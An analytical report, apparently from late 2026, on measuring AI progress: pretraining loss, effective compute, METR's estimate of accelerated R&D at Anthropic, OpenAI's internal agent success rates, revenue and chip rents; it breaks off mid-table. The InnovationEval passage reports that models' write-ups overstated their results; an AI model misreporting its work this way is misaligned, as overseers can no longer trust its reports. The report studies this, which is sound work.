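To separate better pretraining from everything else, one would want many models, all tested on the same text. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the base model beneath each one, meaning the model as it stood after pretraining. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers and then fitted

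ECI = *a* + *b* × (base model's loss) + *c* × (release date)

The constant *c* gives the yearly gain in ECI among models whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Over the same period, the open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

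DeepSeek's R1 is a useful example because its second version, released in May 2025, used the same base model as the first. Epoch AI scored the two versions at 139.7 and 142.0, a gain of 2.3 points in four months. That is a rate of 6.4 points a year, close to Ivanov's estimate, although the uncertainty on a single pair is large.

The result held up when Ivanov made simple changes to the method. Restricting the data to one company's models moved the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the error bars. Still, 19 is a small sample, and if several models share a base, it contains fewer than 19 independent cases. The formula also adds the two sources of progress together, but a better base model might well make later training more effective, in which case progress can't be cleanly divided between them.

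Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and there are good reasons for doubt. All 19 models already used reasoning, so the estimate leaves out one-off jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o1. Developers of open-weight models can also train on answers from stronger closed models, which developers at the frontier can't do.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the 52% estimate. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 a year later, the company's loss fell only slightly, while its ECI score rose by almost 11 points. The frontier as a whole was rising by 14 points a year, so OpenAI's gain was about three-quarters of the frontier's, at the very top of Ivanov's interval. Two models from one company are too few to be conclusive, and the small fall in loss explains some of the gain. But the check suggests that 52% could be too low for a closed developer in a year when it concentrates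 on RL.

### Manipulated losses and code-heavy training

A company can make its model's loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a combined index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about its scores. In an extreme case Ivanov gives, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is.

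This objection applies mainly to future figures. A company has a reason to inflate its loss only once somebody uses loss to restrict what the company does, and OpenAI had already trained the models on its chart when Pachocki proposed a limit. The opposite worry, that a company might make its loss look too low, matters more for the published curves, because each company chose its own test and outsiders can't rerun it.

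A result can overstate progress even if no one intended it to. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that OpenAI tests on code and that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. Such a model would predict OpenAI's codebase better without having improved as much at anything else. Raschka also lists the share of code in the training mix among the things companies are still adjusting.

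Ivanov's data partly address Ord's point. They include losses on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the 52% figure hardly changed whichever one Ivanov used. So code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general when comparing open-weight models.

Code may not have been a fair test of OpenAI's models in 2026. If the company sharply increased the share of code in its training data that winter, loss on code would have dropped quickly while loss on other text fell at about the old rate. That would explain why the ECI didn't speed up and why Anthropic's curve bent so much less. A real leap in pretraining that coincided with slower gains from RL would fit the same facts. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. OpenAI could test Ord's explanation by publishing the same curve for ordinary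 prose.

### If the loss curve went flat

Pretraining loss has stayed flat for two stretches in the past few years, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, but capability kept improving during both. Anthropic's stretch covered three Sonnet models. OpenAI's lasted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, whose lower loss showed that pretraining could still deliver gains. For most of that time, OpenAI's main models had no better base model than GPT-4o's. A flat curve for released models can reflect a company's decision about what is worth building and selling, so it is weak evidence about whether pretraining can still deliver gains.

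Flat losses across a company's unreleased models, on several kinds of text, would be much stronger evidence that pretraining itself had stalled. Researchers would still need to estimate the lowest possible loss on that text, because a model close to it has little left to gain there but could keep improving on harder material that the sample doesn't contain.

Even a real stall would probably slow AI progress rather than end it. If Ivanov's ratio applied to the closed frontier, the ECI would still rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14, and a slowdown of that size takes about a year to show up in the index. It would show up sooner in the loss curve, because companies measure loss before the later training that turns a base model into a product. It is much harder to say how long the remaining gains could last. The longest example so far is OpenAI's flat stretch, during which its models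 gained about 10 ECI points a year for almost three years. Part of that gain came from introducing reasoning, which a company can do only once.

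## Which inputs drive the gains and whether they can keep growing

The slope of a capability curve doesn't show how long progress will continue at that rate. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That pace could come from better methods, which researchers may go on finding for decades, or from increases in spending, which no company can keep up indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, one in four years would cost $150 billion. Companies would run short of money at some point, and the curve might not show this in advance, because each year's gain until then would look like the one before.

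### Effective compute

Researchers combine the main inputs into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical computing × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen since a base year. Doubling either doubles effective compute.

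Because the two multiply, their growth rates add up in logarithms. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Ho and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. In powers of ten, one year's growth is

log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 6 = 0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48

which is a 30-fold increase. Physical computing supplies 47% of it and better methods supply 53%.

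If the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9.5 points. If physical computing then stopped growing, the pace would fall from 14 points a year to a little over 7, as long as methods kept improving at the same rate. Methods would probably improve more slowly, though, because researchers need computing to test new ones.

### Chips, money and training runs

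Epoch AI publishes growth rates for several physical inputs.

| Input | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | 0.70 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5-fold | 0.54 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 |

The rates cover slightly different periods but are consistent. Spending grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so the amount of computing bought grows about 5.2-fold. About three-quarters of the growth in training compute therefore comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

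Of these inputs, training compute looks most likely to slow first, because it is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta plans one with the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would also be about a 2.5-fold increase in a little over a year.

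Companies can put off the limit by training for longer, spreading a run over several sites or giving one run a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030. Over four years, though, fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 625, while 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies chip sales by only 39. The largest run's share of new chips would have to grow 16-fold, which is possible only if that share is now below about 6%.

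Chip performance per dollar has grown in spurts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One flat year would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

### Frontier models trained with less computing than expected

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates have usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) also quotes the statement that many "used considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the operation count includes reinforcement learning.

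Epoch AI's trend gives roughly 10²⁷ operations for a frontier model in spring 2026. Most of the Claude models therefore used at most a tenth as many, and a tenfold gap is almost a year and a half of growth. 10²⁶ operations is also small compared with what available hardware can do. Colossus 2 could do that many in about two days, if an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity.

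This doesn't refute the fivefold trend, which follows the largest training runs by compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" means the larger Mythos and Fable models could still have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The statement suggests that outsiders have overestimated how much physical computing contributed to the gains. Suppose they believed that a company's training compute had grown 125-fold in three years, when it had grown only 12.5-fold. Its annual growth would then have been 2.3-fold instead of fivefold. To produce the same 30-fold growth in effective compute a year, methods would have had to improve 13-fold a year instead of sixfold. This fits Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

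Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The computing counted for a finished model leaves out experiments and abandoned training runs, so a shortage of chips could slow progress by slowing the search for better methods, even if the final runs stayed small.

### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much

Sixfold a year falls between other estimates. Earlier work on pretraining between 2012 and 2023 found about threefold, while estimates for models catching up to an existing level of capability range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

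Catching up is measured by how fast the least compute any model has used to reach a given score falls over time. Based on Epoch AI's compute estimates and a ten-benchmark index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, the median fall across twelve score levels was 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Rates for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary is precise. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that many people think used compute inefficiently, lowers the average to 44-fold but doesn't change the median.

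The frontier estimate concerns how much further the best models could get with the same computing. Unlike a company at the frontier, followers know that the goal is reachable, may know how the leader reached it, and can use distillation, training a small model on a stronger model's answers. Suppose methods improve sixfold in a year, and distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by another factor of three. The follower then needs one-eighteenth of the computing the leader used, but only the sixfold gain helps anyone build a model better than the leader's. If the leader's run used more computing than necessary, the follower's apparent gain is larger still.

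The 16-fold and 60-fold figures are therefore useful for predicting how soon rivals can match a model. Anyone who used the 60-fold figure to calculate effective compute would conclude that physical computing supplies only 28% of frontier growth, and would badly underestimate the effect of a chip shortage.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even the lower estimates overstate how fast the core learning methods improve. It treats the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as a very large one-off gain. It estimates that all other changes to the learning algorithm have together produced perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a company that only built bigger Transformers would appear to be improving its methods every year.

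The essay also warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%, and the company then restores it to 60%. It may record this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the comparison already counts the extra chips at full value, so the same gain is counted twice. These engineering gains are also limited, because a company can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

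The essay's best evidence is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. The essay roughly divides the saving into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. But GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, and methods that matter mainly at large scale would barely affect the comparison.

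Kaplan's statement is evidence against the idea that frontier progress comes mostly from more chips, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from learning algorithms and how much from data or RL. The split affects how long the gains can last, because better data may require paying more human experts every year, while a one-off improvement in design can't be repeated.

### Whether RL gave progress a temporary boost

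RL compute could grow very quickly at first because it started low. If a company uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on RL, it can increase RL a hundredfold while its total compute only about doubles. After that, RL can't grow much faster than the total.

If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount of ability, and the first two increases took a year each, RL's yearly contribution would then fall by 30% if total training compute kept growing fivefold a year. It would fall by 60% if that growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing. Longer reasoning faces a similar limit, because a model that reasons ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much per answer, and customers will accept only a limited number of such increases.

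*METR Time Horizons* finds signs of this pattern in the 80% time horizon, which was nearly flat after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies scaled up RL, and seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3. OpenAI's slow progress on the ECI from o3 to GPT-5 Pro in 2025 also fits the pattern. GPT-5 Pro uses more computing per answer than GPT-5 but scored at most about a point higher. This suggests that more reasoning helped little here, though one pair of models can't establish a general rule.

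Later evidence fits the argument less well. OpenAI's pace picked up again, and in September 2026 the frontier was still close to the trend line for reasoning models. If the boost had completely worn off, scores should have been well below that line.

A partial fade would be much harder to see. If half of the 14 points a year came from RL and other work after pretraining, as Ivanov's open-weight data suggest, a 60% fall in that half would leave almost 10 points a year. With only a year of noisy scores, a researcher could easily miss the change. Faster gains from pretraining could also have hidden it, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much more quickly in February 2026.

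Kaplan's figures suggest that the amount of computing used for RL had not reached a physical limit. If pretraining and RL together took less than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic could greatly increase RL before running out of chips. It might run out of gradable tasks first. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for RL, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gains come from more computing and how much from better ways of using it. The slowdown is plausible, but the public data don't yet show it.

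### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI may now be speeding up the search for better methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

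Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced the estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

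Results from Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting increase in the pace of progress more plausible. Its public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump a poor explanation.

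The comparison may still overstate the recent speed-up, because Anthropic progressed rather slowly before late 2025. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

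METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said they used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but could try many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

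Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers go faster. The METR team was not unanimous about the doubling, and it did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

The result surprised well-informed forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's two estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (about 2 to the power 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. In response, they moved their forecasts to earlier dates. An outsider has reason to make a smaller change, because the public part of the evidence is compatible with almost no acceleration.

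### Why faster coding raises overall progress by less

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on their total output. Coding is only part of research, and unlimited code would not help someone with no ideas to test.

If coding was half of the job and the other half has not sped up, a standard economic formula implies that an eightfold increase in coding output multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Experiments also need computing. A formula from Greenblatt makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour is the researchers' output and computing is what they have for experiments. Software is also only one part of effective compute.

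| Quantity | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | | 8 |
| A researcher's total output | 8^0.5 | 2.8 |
| Software progress, with no extra computing | 2.8^0.55 | 1.8 |
| Growth of effective compute | 0.47 + 0.53 × 1.8 | 1.4 |

The last row uses the shares from the earlier calculation, in which physical computing supplies 47% of growth and keeps its old pace.

Eight times as much code may also contain much less than eight times as much useful work. Models often write longer programs than people do for the same purpose, and they make it easy to build things nobody would have bothered with before. If only half of the new code is equivalent to the old, the researcher's speed-up falls to 2 and the overall speed-up to about 1.2. Kwa's central estimate for researchers is around 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

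In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling to the speed-up researchers would need. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires software progress to be two to three times as fast. If labour and computing matter equally for software progress, the speed-up for researchers has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

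In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12. That agrees with Cotra's figure, but staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa's estimate from code is much lower. Unless AI became far more useful between spring and October, or helps with much besides coding, something else must explain part of the doubling.

Computing for experiments is an obvious candidate for what drives the gains. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing, and that accounting for this extra computing brings AI's share of the gain below half. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and computing grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% puts AI's share at 44%.

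It is reasonable to say that AI caused the past year's extra spending, because faster researchers made it worthwhile. But the distinction between AI's help and extra spending matters for the next few years, because AI's help could grow with each new model, while computing for experiments has to come from the same limited supply of chips as everything else. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, since a company can run more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

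### Whether models can find new methods themselves

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether models can invent new research methods, which counts of code don't measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best result achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

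This is compatible with METR's assessment, because an assistant that sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days can make a researcher much faster without ever producing a good research idea. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Anthropic's own figures show more independence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed tracking how much of its research is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported the result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a project that Claude leads under supervision may need much less originality than a new training method. InnovationEval has so far used only one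 human discovery, and most human research projects would also fail to match a published success.

How long the faster pace can last depends partly on whether AI gets better at choosing research as well as carrying it out. Cotra points out that sustaining a doubled pace requires more and more help from AI, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the human workforce grows no faster than before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks METR examined. If models keep getting faster at running experiments without getting better at choosing them, researchers will work through their best existing ideas sooner, and progress could then slow even with plenty of chips.

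## Whether measured gains appear in real work and revenue

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, starts from the problem that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". In 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how well AI agents do the work that the companies' own employees give them. Revenue and AI chip rental prices are less direct evidence because both depend on many things besides what models can do.

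### Why usefulness can lag behind benchmark scores

Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, and a program usually checks the answer. At work, a request may depend on a decision the team made but never wrote down. Code can pass every automated test and still need cleaning up before a colleague will accept it.

Reliability also matters more at work. VentureBeat, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reported that agents failed about one in three attempts even on structured benchmarks. The index calls models' uneven strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier", citing models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time.

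Failures are expensive because someone has to find them. Todd estimates that Anthropic's tools can do a one-hour coding task for $0.30, while a person would charge $30. If a programmer spends 15 minutes checking each result, that adds $7.50 per task, and redoing a task the agent got wrong costs another $30.

| Agent's success rate | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $34.80 | none |
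| 26% | $30.00 | none |
| 50% | $22.80 | 24% |
| 80% | $13.80 | 54% |
| 95% | $9.30 | 69% |

If checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes, a rise in its success rate from 10% to 26% would be a large gain on a benchmark but would not save any money. If checking took one minute, the agent would start to save money at a success rate of about 3%. Agents will therefore save money first on work that is quick to check, which is also the kind of work that benchmarks mostly contain.

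Checking AI-generated results can be a burden even in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of them on October 6, 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures agents on real requests from its research staff. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. It excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

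Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's follow-up in November used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

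| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but better models may not explain all of them. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers had split their requests evenly between these two kinds of work, the average success rate would have been 52%. If three-quarters of the requests had been for monitoring, the same agents would have averaged about 66%.

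The table could instead understate the improvement if tasks within each time band also got harder. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one team ended its sessions. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company also had much more computing power than the year before.

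OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep using frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this means agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated a similar figure of 1.6 for Anthropic, while Anthropic's own staff estimated about 4. The trade OpenAI offered was hypothetical, so staff faced no consequences for their answers.

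OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks only because the system works under human direction. Researchers interviewed for the November report still complained of poor research judgment and "AI slop". They attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

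Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the process were becoming automated, with people still involved.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with the 80% horizons METR would be expected to measure, as projected from models' ECI scores. For matching models, Naam finds that the projected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

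Naam also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates lead to a similar answer. Two success rates are enough to fix METR's success curve. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two time bands gives these horizons:

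| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The calculation supports Naam's findings on the level of the 80% horizon and its slow growth between June and October. But the growth figure is sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because both time bands are far longer than 16 minutes. If the October success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

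The results are much less discouraging at 50% success. The horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run doubling time of seven months but slower than the little over four months it has measured since 2023. The gap between the horizons themselves is also smaller. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring, about seven times OpenAI's internal figure for October.

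### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

A horizon depends on which tasks are in the sample. METR's suite contains well-specified tasks, and METR has seen a person succeed at most of them. Researchers at OpenAI can ask an agent for anything, including things no one could do with the agent's information and permissions. Naam lists "impossible tasks" among critics' objections, and such tasks could greatly affect the horizon at 80% success.

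If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. On the success curve METR's figures imply for GPT-5, the 94% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 80% horizon. The same 15% would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

The two organisations also define success differently. METR's agents succeed if they pass a check, usually an automatic one. OpenAI's agents succeed only if they finish without anyone stepping in, which may understate their success rate because a researcher may step in after changing their mind or having a better idea. But OpenAI also leaves out uncertain outcomes, which may overstate the rate if those outcomes are common on vague requests that agents handle badly.

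Human completion times are probably the least comparable part of METR's and OpenAI's measurements. METR times professionals who have never seen the project, while OpenAI estimates the times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the codebase, they will be shorter for the same work. For example, if that researcher is three times as fast as a newcomer, a three-hour task on METR's scale is a one-hour task on OpenAI's.

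If human times differed threefold and 15% of requests were impossible, the gap would be about 17-fold, leaving a factor of two to explain. The threefold and 15% figures are invented, but neither is extreme, so METR could have measured its own tasks correctly even with a ratio of 33.

Critics have also objected that the ECI may be the wrong starting point, which is a good objection to the 133-fold figure. That figure gives a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for September, far above other estimates. METR's measured 80% horizon for the frontier was 3 hours in April, and in October Todd thought it was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. The 33-fold figure looks more reasonable. If Naam applied it to the same 12 minutes for OpenAI, the projected horizon would be about 6.6 hours.

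The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, held the ECI record on September 1, so Naam's frontier comparison probably compares one company's model with work done at another. Matching the models avoids this problem. Naam replies more generally that Anthropic should publish the kind of data OpenAI has published, and that until it does, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents do better on real work.

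Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's hours as hours of office work they can hand over unsupervised. An agent with a six-hour horizon on benchmarks may be reliable for only ten or fifteen minutes on ordinary requests. Forecasts that use the benchmark horizon to predict when agents will run whole projects need to allow for this gap. But it is weak evidence that capability is growing slowly, because OpenAI's own success rates doubled or more in seven months.

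### What revenue growth measures

Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game. A developer can train a model for a benchmark, but customers who pay more for AI have probably found more use for it. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annualised rate in early 2026.

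AI companies' combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even when no single company's growth rate rises. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $5 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

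Anthropic's growth sped up at the start of 2026. Todd gives an annualised rate of 81-fold for the first three months, so revenue tripled in that quarter. Todd doubted that this could last because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so much demand. Todd also asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it earned most of the money.

By October, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gave annualised revenue as $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, a total of $105 billion. In Todd's later count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. At 8-fold annual growth, $100 billion would have become almost $170 billion in three months. The two totals make it unlikely that the pace of early 2026 continued, but they don't prove that growth nearly stopped over the summer, because they may use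 different methods or not cover exactly those months.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't change when a customer switches from OpenAI to Anthropic and spends the same amount, but it rises when a customer switches to either from another company, such as Google. Switching to a cheaper supplier reduces measured revenue even if the customer uses AI just as much. Six leading Chinese companies together earn about $11 billion a year, roughly a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, but their share of revenue may not reflect their share of use.

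Price changes are harder to separate out. According to Stewart, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If customers had bought only that fixed level in 2025, a 4.7-fold rise in revenue would have meant 61 times as much work. The true increase in work was presumably much smaller, because many customers moved to newer and more expensive models.

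At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Researchers were running more agents, but OpenAI also attributes part of the recent increase to more expensive models and to changes in how the models and their software behave. A fourfold rise in a company's AI bill therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it got four times as much useful work.

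There is also evidence of new demand. Stewart reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, although this doesn't show how much the new users pay. OpenAI argues that better models create demand by making more work worth doing, such as fixing a process that used to take too much of a specialist's time. This is plausible, but lowering the price of the same model would have much the same effect. Revenue growth therefore shows that AI is becoming more widely useful at current prices, but not whether better models or cheaper ones are responsible.

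### What chip rents measure

Todd's other economic indicator is the price of renting AI chips. If agents can do valuable work and chips are scarce, companies should bid up the rent until it approaches the value of the work an extra chip can do. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour in spring 2026, and Todd estimates that one chip could run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. A typical American office worker earns about $50 an hour, so rents could rise far above $2 if models became good substitutes for such workers.

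Chip rents normally fall about 30% a year because newer chips do more for the same money. In the four months before Todd's spring 2026 article, they rose 30% instead of falling 11%, which left them 46% above the usual trend.

Chip rents rose while the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling. If that cost fell at its average pace over those four months, it dropped by 57%. To keep the same margins while paying 30% more for chips, sellers would have needed to get about three times as much work out of each chip-hour. Better methods can therefore raise the value of chips while lowering the price of the answers they produce.

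But supply affects rents as much as demand does. A delay in delivering new chips or connecting data centres to the grid would raise the rent on existing chips even if no model had improved. A large batch of new chips could lower rents even while models were improving quickly. Companies also rent chips to train models they hope to sell later, so rents partly reflect expectations about future sales, which may be wrong.

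Todd wondered whether the rise was a temporary effect of the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools, and said further increases would be worth watching for. Those four months are too short a period to settle the question. A sustained rise would be more informative if chip supply was growing at its usual pace and companies were renting chips mainly to serve customers.

### Which signals lead capability and which lag it

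The timing of each signal depends on what has to happen between a better model and a change in the data.

| Signal | Timing relative to capability | What could raise it without better models |
|---|---|---|
| Success on delegated work | Close to it, and sometimes ahead of public release | Better choice of tasks, clearer requests |
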